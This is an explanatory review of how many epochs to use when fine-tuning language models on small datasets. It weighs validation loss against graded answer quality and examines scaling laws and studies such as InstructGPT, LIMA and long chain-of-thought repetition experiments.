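# How many epochs to train when fine-tuning a language model on a small dataset

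## What an epoch is, and why small fine-tuning sets differ from pretraining

Fine-tuning takes a language model already trained on a very large body of text and trains it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, so that it answers questions, keeps to a style or does a particular job. An epoch is one full pass over those examples. Validation loss and graded answers often point to different numbers of epochs. Validation loss, which measures the model's fit to held-out examples, tends to be lowest after one or two epochs, but people or models grading the answers may like a later version just as well or better.

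In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples from each of four customers' tasks. Validation loss reached its minimum by about two epochs and then rose through eight, by 40 to 120 percent on the harder tasks. Over the same epochs, scores from a language-model judge held steady or rose. The judge favored these models, because their training data came from a process that refined each response until it passed the same evaluation. The papers on InstructGPT and LIMA, two early instruction-following models, reported a similar mismatch years earlier.

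### One training run in numbers

A pretrained model has learned to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in ordinary text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues that kind of prediction on demonstrations. Each example pairs a prompt $x$ with a response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$, and training lowers the loss

$$\text{loss} = -\big[\log p_\theta(y_1 \mid x) + \log p_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) + \dots + \log p_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})\big]$$

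where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with weights $\theta$, gives to each response token after the prompt and the earlier response tokens. The sum covers the response only. Trainers usually "mask" the prompt, which means that its tokens serve as context and add nothing to the loss. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, a study of training on long worked reasoning, use this form, and O'Neill and colleagues mask in the same way.

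The examples go in a batch at a time. For each batch the software works out how the loss would change with each weight, then moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it. That step is one update, and the learning rate sets its size. So

$$\text{updates} = \frac{\text{epochs} \times \text{examples}}{\text{batch size}}$$

An epoch count is a poor guide to how much training took place unless you also know the dataset size and batch size. With 1,000 examples and a batch size of 32, one epoch is about 31 updates and 15 epochs are about 470, which is not much training. At a batch size of 8, which O'Neill and colleagues use for some of their runs, one epoch over 5,000 examples is 625 updates, more than the 15 epochs in the first case. Kopiczko and colleagues use a batch size of one, so each example produces its own update.

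To track progress, the trainer sets some examples aside and computes the validation loss on them, which is the average negative log-probability per token that the model assigns to the reference responses. Perplexity is the exponential of this loss. A loss of 0.69 nats (units of natural logarithm) is a perplexity of 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens at every step. Token accuracy is a cruder measure, the share of reference tokens that the model ranks as most probable. It ignores confidence, so it can stay the same while the loss changes. All of these measures score the model on text it did not generate. Overfitting means that fit to the training examples improves while a held-out measure gets worse. Held-out measures can disagree, so any claim of overfitting should specify which one was used.

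LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the model's original weights fixed and trains a pair of thin matrices for each large weight matrix, adding their product to it. The rank, the narrow dimension of the thin matrices, determines how many parameters are trained. At rank 64, O'Neill and colleagues trained between 3.1 and 12.6 percent of the parameters and recovered a median 98 percent of the validation-loss improvement from full fine-tuning. LoRA needed a learning rate about 33 times higher than full fine-tuning did, but validation loss began to rise after about two epochs with either method.

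### A checkpoint is not a finished run

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. Training once for 15 epochs, saving a checkpoint after each, and picking the best one can give the wrong number of epochs, because the learning rate usually changes during the run. It rises from near zero during a warmup and then decays until the last update, so the weights change a lot early on and less towards the end.

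Suppose the warmup takes the first 10 percent of updates, as in Kopiczko and colleagues, and the learning rate then falls to zero along a cosine curve. At the end of epoch 3, the learning rate is still at 97 percent of its peak in a 15-epoch run, but it has reached zero in a 3-epoch run. Both models have seen every example three times and had about 94 updates, but only the model from the 3-epoch run has had the small final updates that let its weights settle.

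O'Neill and colleagues measured the effect of this decay on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. At their standard LoRA learning rate, one-epoch runs with cosine decay beat constant-rate runs in all six matched comparisons, by a mean of 0.045 nats. They also trained one model for eight epochs at a constant rate. Its validation loss was about the same as with decay (0.13 against 0.14), but it scored 0.15 on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, compared with 0.39 with decay. Although this is only one run, it suggests that some of the damage people attribute to repetition comes from training too long at a high learning rate.

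Intermediate checkpoints can even rank two training recipes incorrectly. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) pretrained small models either on eight passes over one corpus or on a mixture in which half the tokens came from a subset repeated 32 times. Halfway through training, the eight-pass models looked clearly better, with a loss 0.068 bits per byte above that of models trained on all-new text, compared with 0.116 for the mixture. The order reversed only in the last tenth of training, and by the end the eight-pass models were 0.169 above the all-new-text models, while the mixture was about 0.14 above.

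For this reason, Kopiczko et al. and O'Neill et al. train every epoch count as a separate run with its own warmup and decay. Someone who only wants a model to deploy can instead use the best checkpoint from one long run. But if that checkpoint comes from epoch 3, a separate 3-epoch run might not have matched it.

### Three questions about repetition

"Would more epochs help?" can mean at least three things.

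Most people who ask how many epochs to train for already have a dataset and want to know whether to pass over it 3 times or 15. The longer run makes five times as many updates, so if it produces a better model, the reason may be the repetition or simply more training. The main epoch experiment by O'Neill and colleagues also keeps the dataset fixed, training on 5,000 examples for 1, 2, 4 or 8 epochs.

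Someone who could still collect more data can choose between training on new examples and repeating the ones they have. At batch size 32, about 470 updates will cover 15,000 examples once or 1,000 examples fifteen times. Holding the number of updates fixed separates the effect of repetition from the effect of training longer. Kopiczko and colleagues did this with nested subsets of 200 to 51,200 examples, training for up to 256 epochs and never more than 51,200 updates. Small sets repeated many times did better on reasoning benchmarks than larger sets repeated less. O'Neill and colleagues ran a narrower comparison, replacing repeated passes over 5,000 examples with fresh examples, and the fresh examples gave lower validation loss every time. The two studies used different data and measured different outcomes, so these results can both be right.

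The last possibility is to reuse the same prompts with new responses. Fifteen different responses to each of 1,000 prompts make 15,000 examples. In one epoch, the model sees every prompt fifteen times but no response twice, so it has no single response to memorize for each prompt. Chai and Xiong tried a milder form of variation in pretraining, splitting the same text into different tokens on each pass. This raised loss slightly at one and four epochs but lowered it by 0.154 bits per byte at sixteen, which hints that variation helps mainly when repetition is heavy.

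People often use advice on one of these questions to answer another. For example, if training on 1,000 examples for fifteen epochs beats training on 15,000 examples for one, that is a reason to repeat a small set instead of gathering a large one. It doesn't show whether fifteen epochs on the 1,000 examples are better than five.

### Repetition in pretraining

Much of the suspicion of repeated data comes from pretraining, where a single pass was long the norm. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, asked what happens when the text runs out. They trained more than 400 models of 10 million to 9 billion parameters, each with a full learning-rate schedule of its own, and fitted a formula to the final held-out loss. Their starting point was the Chinchilla scaling law, which predicts loss from the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training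 tokens $D$:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The other letters are fitted constants, and $E$ is a floor that no amount of scale removes. This law treats every token as new. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced $D$ with a smaller quantity, the effective data $D'$:

$$D' = U_D + U_D R_D^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R_D/R_D^{*}}\right)$$

Here $U_D$ is the number of unique tokens, $R_D$ is the number of repeats (epochs minus one), and $R_D^{*}$ is a fitted constant of about 15. While $R_D$ is small, a repeated token counts for almost as much as a new one, but each further repeat counts for less. With $R_D^{*} = 15$, four epochs are worth one epoch on 3.7 times as much unique text. Sixteen epochs are worth 10.5 times as much, sixty-four are worth 15.8 times, and the limit is 16 times. A similar formula discounts parameters when a model is too large for its data.

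A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens finished with a validation loss only 0.5 percent higher than the same model trained for one epoch on 178 billion tokens. Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, call four epochs a widely cited practical limit.

The formula's predicted loss never rises with more epochs. Muennighoff and colleagues did see loss rise in their runs when they trained for enough epochs, and they note that the formula badly underestimates the loss of models trained for 44 epochs. They left this effect out of the formula because they expected suitable regularization to prevent it.

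### What later work changed

Work of 2025 and 2026 has put the rise back in. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, count every token at full value in the Chinchilla law and add a separate penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form the penalty is

$$P \cdot R_D \cdot \frac{N}{U_D}$$

so it grows with the number of repeats and the size of the model, and shrinks as unique text increases. Weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero at each update, makes a large difference. Raising it to ten times the standard setting cut the coefficient $P$ by about 70 percent. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found the best weight decay to be 30 times standard practice when data are scarce. Any tolerable number of epochs is therefore partly a fact about the settings, and *Improving Data-Constrained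 Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) criticizes existing recommendations for keeping those settings fixed across model sizes.

A larger dataset can also be repeated more times before the gain levels off. Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* for a standard case of linear regression. They found that $K$ epochs are worth nearly as much as one pass over $K$ times as much new data, as long as $K$ is much smaller than the logarithm of the dataset size. Beyond that, the gain levels off. Their language-model pretraining runs showed the same pattern, and the levelling-off point rose in line with the logarithm of the dataset size.

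The newest figures are those of Chai and Xiong, from September 2026. They define a critical epoch count $R_c$, at which repeated tokens are worth on average half as much as fresh ones, and find

$$R_c \approx 2.7\,(D/N)^{0.24}$$

That comes to four or five epochs for runs of up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and about ten at 300. A second epoch was nearly as good as new text at every budget. So "about four" holds for modest budgets, but the number varies. When every model had the same billion unique tokens, the lowest loss came after about 15 epochs for the model with 127 million parameters and after fewer than 4 for the one with 2 billion. These models are small and were trained without weight decay, and held-out loss was the only outcome measured. Zuo and colleagues also point to Phi-4, a Microsoft model that reportedly gained from up to 12 epochs on synthetic data.

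### Why the pretraining figures do not settle the small case

One of these laws gives an implausible prediction when applied to a small fine-tuning set. A thousand examples of 500 tokens each are half a million tokens, which for a model with 8 billion parameters is one token per 16,000 parameters. Chai and Xiong fit the extra loss from repetition as $0.0203\,z^{1.07}$ bits per byte, where $z$ is the number of extra epochs times the parameters per unique token. For a second epoch $z$ is 16,000, and the predicted extra loss is about 640 bits per byte, while guessing every byte at random gives a total loss of 8 bits per byte.

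Nobody proposes using the law like this, and Chai and Xiong show a fitted loss surface failing outside the range it was fitted on. The answer is absurd because their models start from random weights and have to learn everything from the repeated text. A pretrained model already has its grammar, its facts and most of its skills before fine-tuning begins.

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, put a number on that head start at OpenAI. They fine-tuned models on Python code after pretraining on ordinary text, and asked how much additional Python a model trained from scratch would have needed to reach the same loss. This "effective data transferred" followed a power law when fine-tuning data were scarce:

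$$D_T = k\,(D_F)^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta}$$

$D_F$ is the size of the fine-tuning set in characters, and for text to Python, $\alpha$ was 0.18 and $\beta$ was 0.38. For a model with 40 million parameters and a fine-tuning set of 300,000 characters of Python, pretraining was worth as much as about a thousand times that amount of fine-tuning data. With these exponents, using ten times as much fine-tuning data divides that multiple by about 6.6, so pretraining helps most when the set is small.

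However, the study is mostly of historical interest as a guide to how many epochs to train. It used raw code rather than prompts and responses. Its smallest runs ended before the 3,000-step warmup had finished, which Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge as a confound. They also trained each model to its best early-stopping point, so the number of passes depended on loss by design.

Most people also don't fine-tune to lower validation loss. A prompt usually has many good responses, and validation loss measures how closely the model predicts one of them. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mostly draws out abilities the pretrained model already has. On that view, later passes make the model more confident in its own way of reasoning, which can reach the right answer even though it differs from the held-out responses. They offer this as an interpretation and say they found no definite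 mechanism. The interpretation also seems less plausible for examples that contain facts or skills the base model lacks.

O'Neill and colleagues planned to use the data-constrained law as their reference for how repeated passes lose value, but gave up on fitting a decay constant once validation loss began to rise. Their stated reason was that the law describes training loss, but Muennighoff and colleagues fitted it to held-out loss. They were still right to drop the fit, because the law's curve can only fall and flatten, while their validation loss rose after the second epoch.

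## The case for many epochs on instruction data

Some developers of chat models have seen validation loss rise after the first epoch and kept training. Their reasoning starts from what a small set of examples can teach a model. When OpenAI gave its base model GPT-3 a definition of "serendipity" and asked for a sentence using the word, GPT-3 wrote three more definitions, each followed by the same request. It could write sentences, but it had not learned to answer a request instead of continuing the text.

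On this view, a small curated set teaches the model a manner of responding, while the knowledge comes from pretraining. A thousand examples can show that manner clearly, but one pass over them may be only about thirty small updates, so the model needs several passes before it reliably responds that way. Held-out loss is the wrong test of whether it does, because it measures how well the model predicts the exact words of someone else's answer.

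*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) contains the best-known version of the first part of this argument. Its "superficial alignment hypothesis" holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment, the training that fits it for users, teaches it which formats to use with them. The hypothesis is about how few examples you need, and it doesn't follow that you should repeat them fifteen times. The case for doing so rests on what people observed when they trained for longer.

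### InstructGPT

A year before LIMA, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three stages. First, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on example responses written by contractors. Next, it trained a reward model to predict how contractors ranked several outputs for the same prompt. Finally, it used reinforcement learning to push the fine-tuned model towards outputs that the reward model scored highly.

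For the first stage, OpenAI trained models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters on 12,725 prompts for 16 epochs. It used residual dropout of 0.2, which randomly zeroes a fifth of the values each layer outputs during training and so makes exact memorization harder. The learning rate followed a cosine decay to a tenth of its starting value.

Ouyang and colleagues found that validation loss began to rise after one epoch, but further epochs improved both the reward model's score and human preference ratings. They chose their final supervised models by reward-model score on validation prompts because it predicted human preferences better than validation loss did. The reward model was also a reasonable stand-in for the contractors, since it predicted their choices about 72 percent of the time, roughly as often as they agreed with one another.

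OpenAI chose 16 epochs after some testing. According to an appendix, it tuned the number of epochs by "geometric search", which means trying values that grow by a constant factor, such as 2, 4, 8 and 16. That implies runs of different lengths, which is the comparison this question needs. But the paper doesn't report scores from the search, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether 16 epochs beat 4 by a wide or narrow margin.

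The early rise in validation loss may also be partly due to how OpenAI built the dataset. Contractors often wrote one instruction with several worked examples, and OpenAI made multiple training items from the same instruction by sampling different examples. A single epoch therefore repeated some instructions.

The final InstructGPT models did not start from the ones fine-tuned for 16 epochs, a detail that people who cite the paper for 16 epochs tend to leave out. For reinforcement learning, OpenAI ran a separate two-epoch fine-tuning with 10 percent pretraining data mixed in, and chose the learning rate for low validation loss on both kinds of data. It also tried one epoch and found that the final models were not very sensitive to the choice. The paper therefore supports 16 epochs for a supervised model that will be used as is, but it is better evidence for two epochs when the model will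 go on to reinforcement learning.

OpenAI did use validation loss when it trained the reward model. It trained that model for only one epoch because more epochs quickly made the validation loss worse. A reward model is meant to predict which output a person will prefer, and its validation loss measures exactly that. For a model that writes answers, validation loss doesn't directly measure how good the answers are.

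The 16-epoch models did lose some general ability. On reading tests with no worked examples in the prompt, the 175-billion-parameter version scored lower than GPT-3 on DROP, which requires some arithmetic (15.8 versus 27.5), and on SQuAD 2.0 (57.7 versus 64.3), but higher on QuAC (45.2 versus 42.6). These scores are for finished models only, so they can't separate the effect of 16 epochs from the effect of the demonstrations.

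### LIMA

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on exactly 1,000 examples. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction, wrote another 200, and adapted 50 from an existing dataset. They wanted varied prompts but responses in one uniform style, that of a helpful assistant.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" trained for 15 epochs, which it calls standard and doesn't justify further. The optimizer was AdamW with $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.95$ and a weight decay of 0.1. The learning rate fell linearly from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-6}$ with no warmup, and the batch size was 32. Dropout increased from zero at the bottom layer to 0.3 at the top.

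Although LIMA's training ran for 15 epochs, the final model is a checkpoint from between the 5th and 10th. Zhou and colleagues found that perplexity did not track the quality of the answers, so they picked checkpoints by hand, judging by responses to 50 development prompts. At a batch size of 32, that range is 156 to 313 updates out of 469, when the learning rate was still 70 to 40 percent of its starting value. Someone who trains for 15 epochs and keeps the last checkpoint is therefore not following the LIMA recipe.

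LIMA is the standard citation for ignoring validation loss because of a result in its Appendix B. As training went on, perplexity rose on 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange examples, which would normally be a sign of overfitting. But the grades that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) gave the model's answers for helpfulness, on a scale from 1 to 6, rose too. Zhou and colleagues report similar trends for models of 7 and 30 billion parameters and for other mixtures of training data, so this was probably not a fluke of one run.

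### How much weight LIMA can carry

The improvement in quality was small. In Appendix B, the axis for grades is marked from 3.9 to 4.2, while the axis for perplexity is marked from 6 to 10. By comparison, filtering Stack Exchange data for quality and style raised the grade by 0.5 points in the team's experiments on a 7-billion-parameter model. If the same grader is a fair guide, cleaning the data is a better use of limited time than tuning the number of epochs.

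The two curves also describe different prompts. Perplexity is measured on Stack Exchange answers, while quality is graded on the 300 test prompts, 230 from the team and 70 from Reddit. A model can get worse at predicting Stack Exchange posts while getting better at answering other kinds of requests. A cleaner test would measure loss and quality on the same prompts.

The grader was a 2023 model working from a rubric that reserves the top mark for answers that are easy to read because they use headings, bullet points or numbered lists. LIMA's training responses have a consistent, tidy format, so a checkpoint that had absorbed more of that format could earn higher grades with no better content. Zhou and colleagues might fairly reply that they set out to teach format, but the rising grades are then weak evidence about anything else.

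A harder problem is that every point on the curve comes from a checkpoint within a longer run. The paper reports no runs of 3 or 5 epochs in which the learning rate decayed fully. Later checkpoints had seen the examples more often, but they had also trained at a lower learning rate, and either could have raised the grades. The team also chose a checkpoint from the middle of the run, although the last one should have been best if quality kept rising with training. Perhaps the grades levelled off, or perhaps people reading the answers saw faults that ChatGPT missed.

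Choosing a checkpoint by hand can also make it look better than it is. The 50 development prompts came from the same group of authors who wrote 200 of the training prompts, and according to a footnote, this group had been in significant contact with the authors who wrote the test prompts. The final comparison reduces this problem because crowd workers judged LIMA's answers to prompts that had not been used in the selection. But the paper reports no scores for the checkpoints that weren't chosen, so the most one can conclude is that somewhere between 5 and 10 epochs produced a good model.

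A forum post called *MetaAI* criticized the evaluation more broadly, and two of its complaints bear on epochs. LIMA reported no standard benchmarks, and its team had written most of the test prompts. Asking people which of two answers they prefer is a good way to test whether a model has learned a manner of responding, but it can miss harm from the extra passes, because a model could lose knowledge or become much more repetitive across samples without losing many of those comparisons. LIMA's human study also drew a single answer per prompt and penalized repeated tokens during sampling, which would hide some of that damage. A commenter replied that human judgments are generally better than most benchmarks, but people comparing single answers still can't see harm that only appears across many samples or on other tasks.

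Another experiment in the paper gives some reason to doubt that more training helps. Zhou and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on increasing amounts of Stack Exchange data, up to a 16-fold increase, and ChatGPT's grades of its responses stayed flat. They say they kept the hyperparameters the same. If that includes the 15 epochs, the largest run had 16 times as many updates as the smallest but scored no higher. Either the model had already learned all it could of the style, or ChatGPT's grades didn't capture any further improvement.

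### Fifteen epochs on the longest responses

Later work adopted LIMA's recipe. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) selected the 1,000 examples with the longest responses from Alpaca, a set of 52,000 machine-written instructions and responses, and trained Llama-2-7B on them for 15 epochs. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model to one trained on LIMA's data in 46 percent of comparisons and preferred the LIMA model in 28 percent. Human judges, told to ignore length, preferred it to a model trained on all of Alpaca in 71 percent of 425 judgments.

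That last comparison is weak evidence for many epochs on little data over few epochs on a lot, because the runs differed in nearly everything else too. The full Alpaca run, which lasted only 3 epochs, used twice the learning rate, no weight decay, and a context of 512 tokens, against 2,048 for the small set. Zhao and colleagues took their settings for each dataset size from earlier work, including LIMA for the small sets. They used 15 epochs for every 1,000-example set, so their main comparisons don't test whether 15 was a good choice.

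The same number of epochs also meant far fewer updates than in LIMA, because the batches were four times as large. The update counts below are rounded.

| Run | Examples | Epochs | Batch size | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues, 175B | 12,725 | 16 | 8 | 25,450 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 1.3B and 6B | 12,725 | 16 | 32 | 6,360 |
| Zhou and colleagues, 65B, whole run | 1,000 | 15 | 32 | 470 |
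| Zhou and colleagues, 65B, checkpoints considered | 1,000 | 5 to 10 | 32 | 160 to 310 |
| Zhao and colleagues, 7B, longest responses | 1,000 | 15 | 128 | 120 |
| Zhao and colleagues, 7B, all of Alpaca | 52,000 | 3 | 128 | 1,220 |

Zhao and colleagues made about a tenth as many updates in 15 epochs on 1,000 examples as in 3 epochs on the full set. Their 15-epoch run made as many updates as LIMA's did in fewer than 4 epochs. The learning rates were similar, so it's quite possible that they needed 15 epochs just to move the weights far enough at that batch size.

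One experiment tracked quality from epoch to epoch. A Llama-2-7B model was trained on the long responses after GPT-3.5 had rewritten them, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic comparison with GPT-4 Turbo's answers, kept improving as training went on. After an early stage, its answers also got shorter. Model judges tend to favor long answers, so that bias is unlikely to explain the later gains. This is the paper's best evidence for long training, but it comes from one model and, like LIMA's curve, from a single training run with a falling learning rate. The run also added random noise to the input embeddings (NEFTune), so the model never saw exactly the same input twice.

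Zhao and colleagues describe long responses as harder to overfit because training loss, as a share of its starting value, fell more slowly on the 1,000 longest examples than on the 1,000 shortest or a random 1,000. The claim is plausible but unproven. The slower fall shows that long responses are harder to fit, but the paper reports no held-out loss for these runs, so it doesn't show that they are harder to overfit. Models trained on the long examples were better, winning 72 percent of comparisons against those trained on the random Alpaca set, but the long examples also contain far more text to learn from.

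The paper reports the benchmarks that the critic of LIMA asked for. After 15 epochs on LIMA's data, Llama-2-7B averaged 55.9 percent on four tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 53.1 percent before fine-tuning. With the rewritten long responses, the average was 56.4. About four fifths of that second gain came from TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely changed, and the score on Winogrande, a test of common sense, fell by just over a point. So 15 epochs on a small set, or about 120 updates, did no serious harm to the model's knowledge. Multiple-choice tests like these can't show whether it became worse at following unusual instructions.

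### Later runs of separate lengths

The mismatch also appears when each epoch count gets its own complete run. O'Neill and colleagues saw it on customers' tasks, and Kopiczko and colleagues found that accuracy on long reasoning problems kept improving with more epochs even as validation loss rose. Both results make it less likely that the earlier mismatch was caused by the use of checkpoints or a weak grader, although neither study used general chat data like LIMA's. The mismatch does not always appear. In *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), a study of code generation, the epoch with the lowest validation loss was also among the best at solving a problem at least once in 100 attempts.

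## The case for many epochs on long reasoning examples

The strongest evidence for training many epochs comes from long chain-of-thought data. Each example contains a problem and thousands of tokens of reasoning before the answer, usually written by a stronger model. A program can check most of the final answers, so the results, unlike LIMA's, don't depend on a grader's taste. Good examples are expensive to make, and some developers train on a small set for several epochs (5 in the s1 recipe and 15 in LIMO's). But as Kopiczko and colleagues point out, reports on such models usually give the number of epochs without testing alternatives.

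Two studies from 2026 tested this, and both found that several epochs beat one by a wide margin. In the first, however, much of the gain came from models learning to finish their answers, so the result may not apply to other data.

### The same number of updates on fewer examples

Kopiczko and colleagues started from Olmo3-7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, all base models with no instruction training. Their examples came from Dolci, a collection that was made to train the Olmo 3 models and mixes math, code, precise instructions and general conversation. They left out examples longer than 10,000 tokens.

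They tested the models on AIME, a math competition with 30 problems a year whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The models answered each AIME problem 16 times and each GPQA question 4 times, with up to 30,000 tokens per answer.

The table shows average accuracy over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA, in percent. Every run made 51,200 updates. The token accuracy is for Olmo3-7B on 200 of its training examples.

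| Epochs | Examples | Token accuracy | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 75.7 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 25,600 | 78.8 | 22.6 | 18.9 | 16.2 |
| 4 | 12,800 | 84.1 | 27.6 | 25.4 | 21.8 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 92.2 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 98.0 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 100.0 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 64 | 800 | 100.0 | 38.9 | 34.4 | 18.7 |
| 128 | 400 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

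Olmo3-7B reached 39 percent after 32 epochs on 1,600 examples, compared with 17 percent after one epoch on 51,200. Its pass@16 on AIME 2024 (the share of problems solved by at least one of 16 answers) was also higher with more epochs, at 80 percent after 16 epochs on 3,200 examples compared with 46.7 percent after one epoch.

A second experiment in the paper is more useful for someone whose dataset is already fixed. Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B on math solutions written by Qwen3-8B and reported results at 6,400 and 25,600 updates, so several datasets were tested at two epoch counts. On the same 1,600 examples, going from 4 to 16 epochs raised average accuracy from 22.1 to 35.5 percent. On 3,200 examples, going from 2 to 8 raised it from 17.3 to 33.3 percent. On 800 examples, going from 8 to 32 raised it only from 25.4 to 30.1 percent. The longer runs also made four times as many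 updates, but for data like this, stopping after two or four epochs clearly loses a lot of accuracy.

### Learning to finish

Olmo3-7B models trained for one epoch finished only 24 percent of their outputs, compared with 89 percent for those trained for 32 epochs. The remaining outputs ran until they hit the 30,000-token limit, three times the length of the longest training example, and an output with no final answer counts as wrong.

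This explains why Olmo3-7B scored below chance on GPQA. It scored 11.5 percent after one epoch on 51,200 examples and 20.2 percent after four epochs on 12,800, while random guessing among four options would score 25 percent. Part of the gain from more epochs therefore comes from the model answering at all, which it mostly fails to do after one epoch.

An appendix added in the revised paper helps show how large that part is. It sorts 792 GPQA outputs from each of three Olmo3-7B models by whether they ended. The overall scores are somewhat higher than in the paper's main results, but the pattern is the same.

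| Epochs | Examples | Outputs that ended | Correct, of those that ended | Correct, of all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 30.8% | 43.0% | 13.3% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 61.6% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 98.6% | 40.6% | 40.0% |

Accuracy among finished outputs barely changed. If the single-epoch model had finished as often as the 16-epoch model and kept its 43 percent accuracy on finished outputs, it would have scored about 42 percent overall, slightly more than the 16-epoch model did.

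That calculation probably favors the single-epoch model too much, because the questions it finished were probably easier. The 16-epoch model finished nearly all the questions, including the hard ones, and was right almost as often. Still, it finished 537 more outputs and got 212 more correct, and random guessing on 537 questions would get about 134 right. Most of the gain on GPQA could therefore come simply from having an answer to score.

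AIME is harder to explain this way, since a guess among a thousand whole numbers is almost never right. Olmo3-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 still rose from 17.7 percent after one epoch to 42.3 percent after 16. The extra correct answers must have come from reasoning that worked, though the single-epoch model might have been capable of the same reasoning if it had finished its outputs. Forcing every unfinished output to give an answer would help show whether the gain came from better reasoning or from finishing more often.

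It is also unclear why repeating examples teaches a model to stop. With a batch size of one, every run of 51,200 updates trained on 51,200 endings, including the single-epoch runs. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that models need repeated exposure to learn the convention of ending a long chain of reasoning, but that mostly restates the result.

Learning to finish is a real improvement for someone who needs a working reasoning model. But it is a poor reason to train for 32 epochs on ordinary chat responses of a few hundred tokens, because a model usually learns to end those after far fewer epochs.

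### When to stop repeating

Kopiczko and colleagues propose using token accuracy on the training examples to decide when to stop. They argue that further epochs add little once it approaches 100 percent. Validation loss, which kept rising, would have been a bad guide.

The rule fits Olmo3-7B, whose accuracy stays between 38 and 39 percent from 16 epochs onward, but it fits the Qwen models less well. Qwen3-8B peaked at 16 epochs and had lost seven points by 128. Qwen3-4B peaked at 29.1 percent after 8 epochs, when its token accuracy was 96.1 percent, and then fell to 12.4 percent, not far above its single-epoch score. Training the 4B model until it had memorized everything would have meant going past its peak. High token accuracy is therefore better treated as a sign that the gains are nearly over than as a target.

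The decline may not come from repetition alone. Because the number of updates is fixed, the 128-epoch run has only 400 examples, which may be too few. The learning rate may also be a cause. Kopiczko and colleagues chose it for each model by trying several values on the single-epoch run with 51,200 examples, then kept it for every other run. This favors the single-epoch run, so tuning is unlikely to explain why repetition did better. But the rate may have been too high for long repetition, especially for Qwen3-4B, which used $3 \times 10^{-5}$ while the other two models used $2 \times 10^{-5}$. A lower rate might have moved Qwen3-4B's peak beyond 8 epochs.

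Each configuration also ran only once, with one random seed. On a test of 30 problems, solving one more problem in any of its 16 attempts raises pass@16 by 3.3 points, so the differences between 16, 32 and 64 epochs for Olmo3-7B are not meaningful. The difference between 17 and 39 percent is far too large to dismiss as noise, and all three models show the same early rise.

The paper's test for lost general ability is narrower than its conclusion. It compares repeated passes over 200 examples with single passes over larger sets, matched by number of updates. Scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell in both cases but less with repetition, which Kopiczko and colleagues call a "strictly better tradeoff". But they scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the answer options, so the model never had to write anything. It could keep its score and still get worse at following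 instructions. The test also doesn't show how well a model trained for many epochs performs after further training.

### Wrong answers and weak teachers

Training on wrong solutions can work about as well as training on correct ones, which suggests that the model is not learning new mathematics from the examples. Kopiczko and colleagues split Qwen3-8B's solutions by whether the final answer was correct and trained Olmo3-7B on each group separately for 6,400 updates. After 16 epochs on 400 wrong solutions, the model scored 29.3 percent on GPQA, 40.0 on AIME 2024 and 33.3 on AIME 2025. After 16 epochs on 400 correct solutions, it scored 23.4, 37.3 and 34.2. More epochs on fewer examples helped in both groups, though the GPQA score fell to 16.4 percent after 32 epochs on 200 correct solutions.

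They suggest that wrong solutions tend to come from harder problems, and that a serious attempt at a hard problem is useful even when it fails. That may be right, but the apparent advantage of wrong solutions is probably noise. When the same teacher's solutions weren't separated by correctness, 16 epochs on 400 examples gave an average of 26.1 percent. The wrong and correct groups averaged about 34 and 32. A mixture should score between them, so it seems that the draw of 400 examples can change the average by several points. The results support only the weaker claim that wrong answers did no visible harm. An appendix to the first version of the paper said that incorrect examples lowered performance and weakened the gains from repetition, but the revised version drops that statement.

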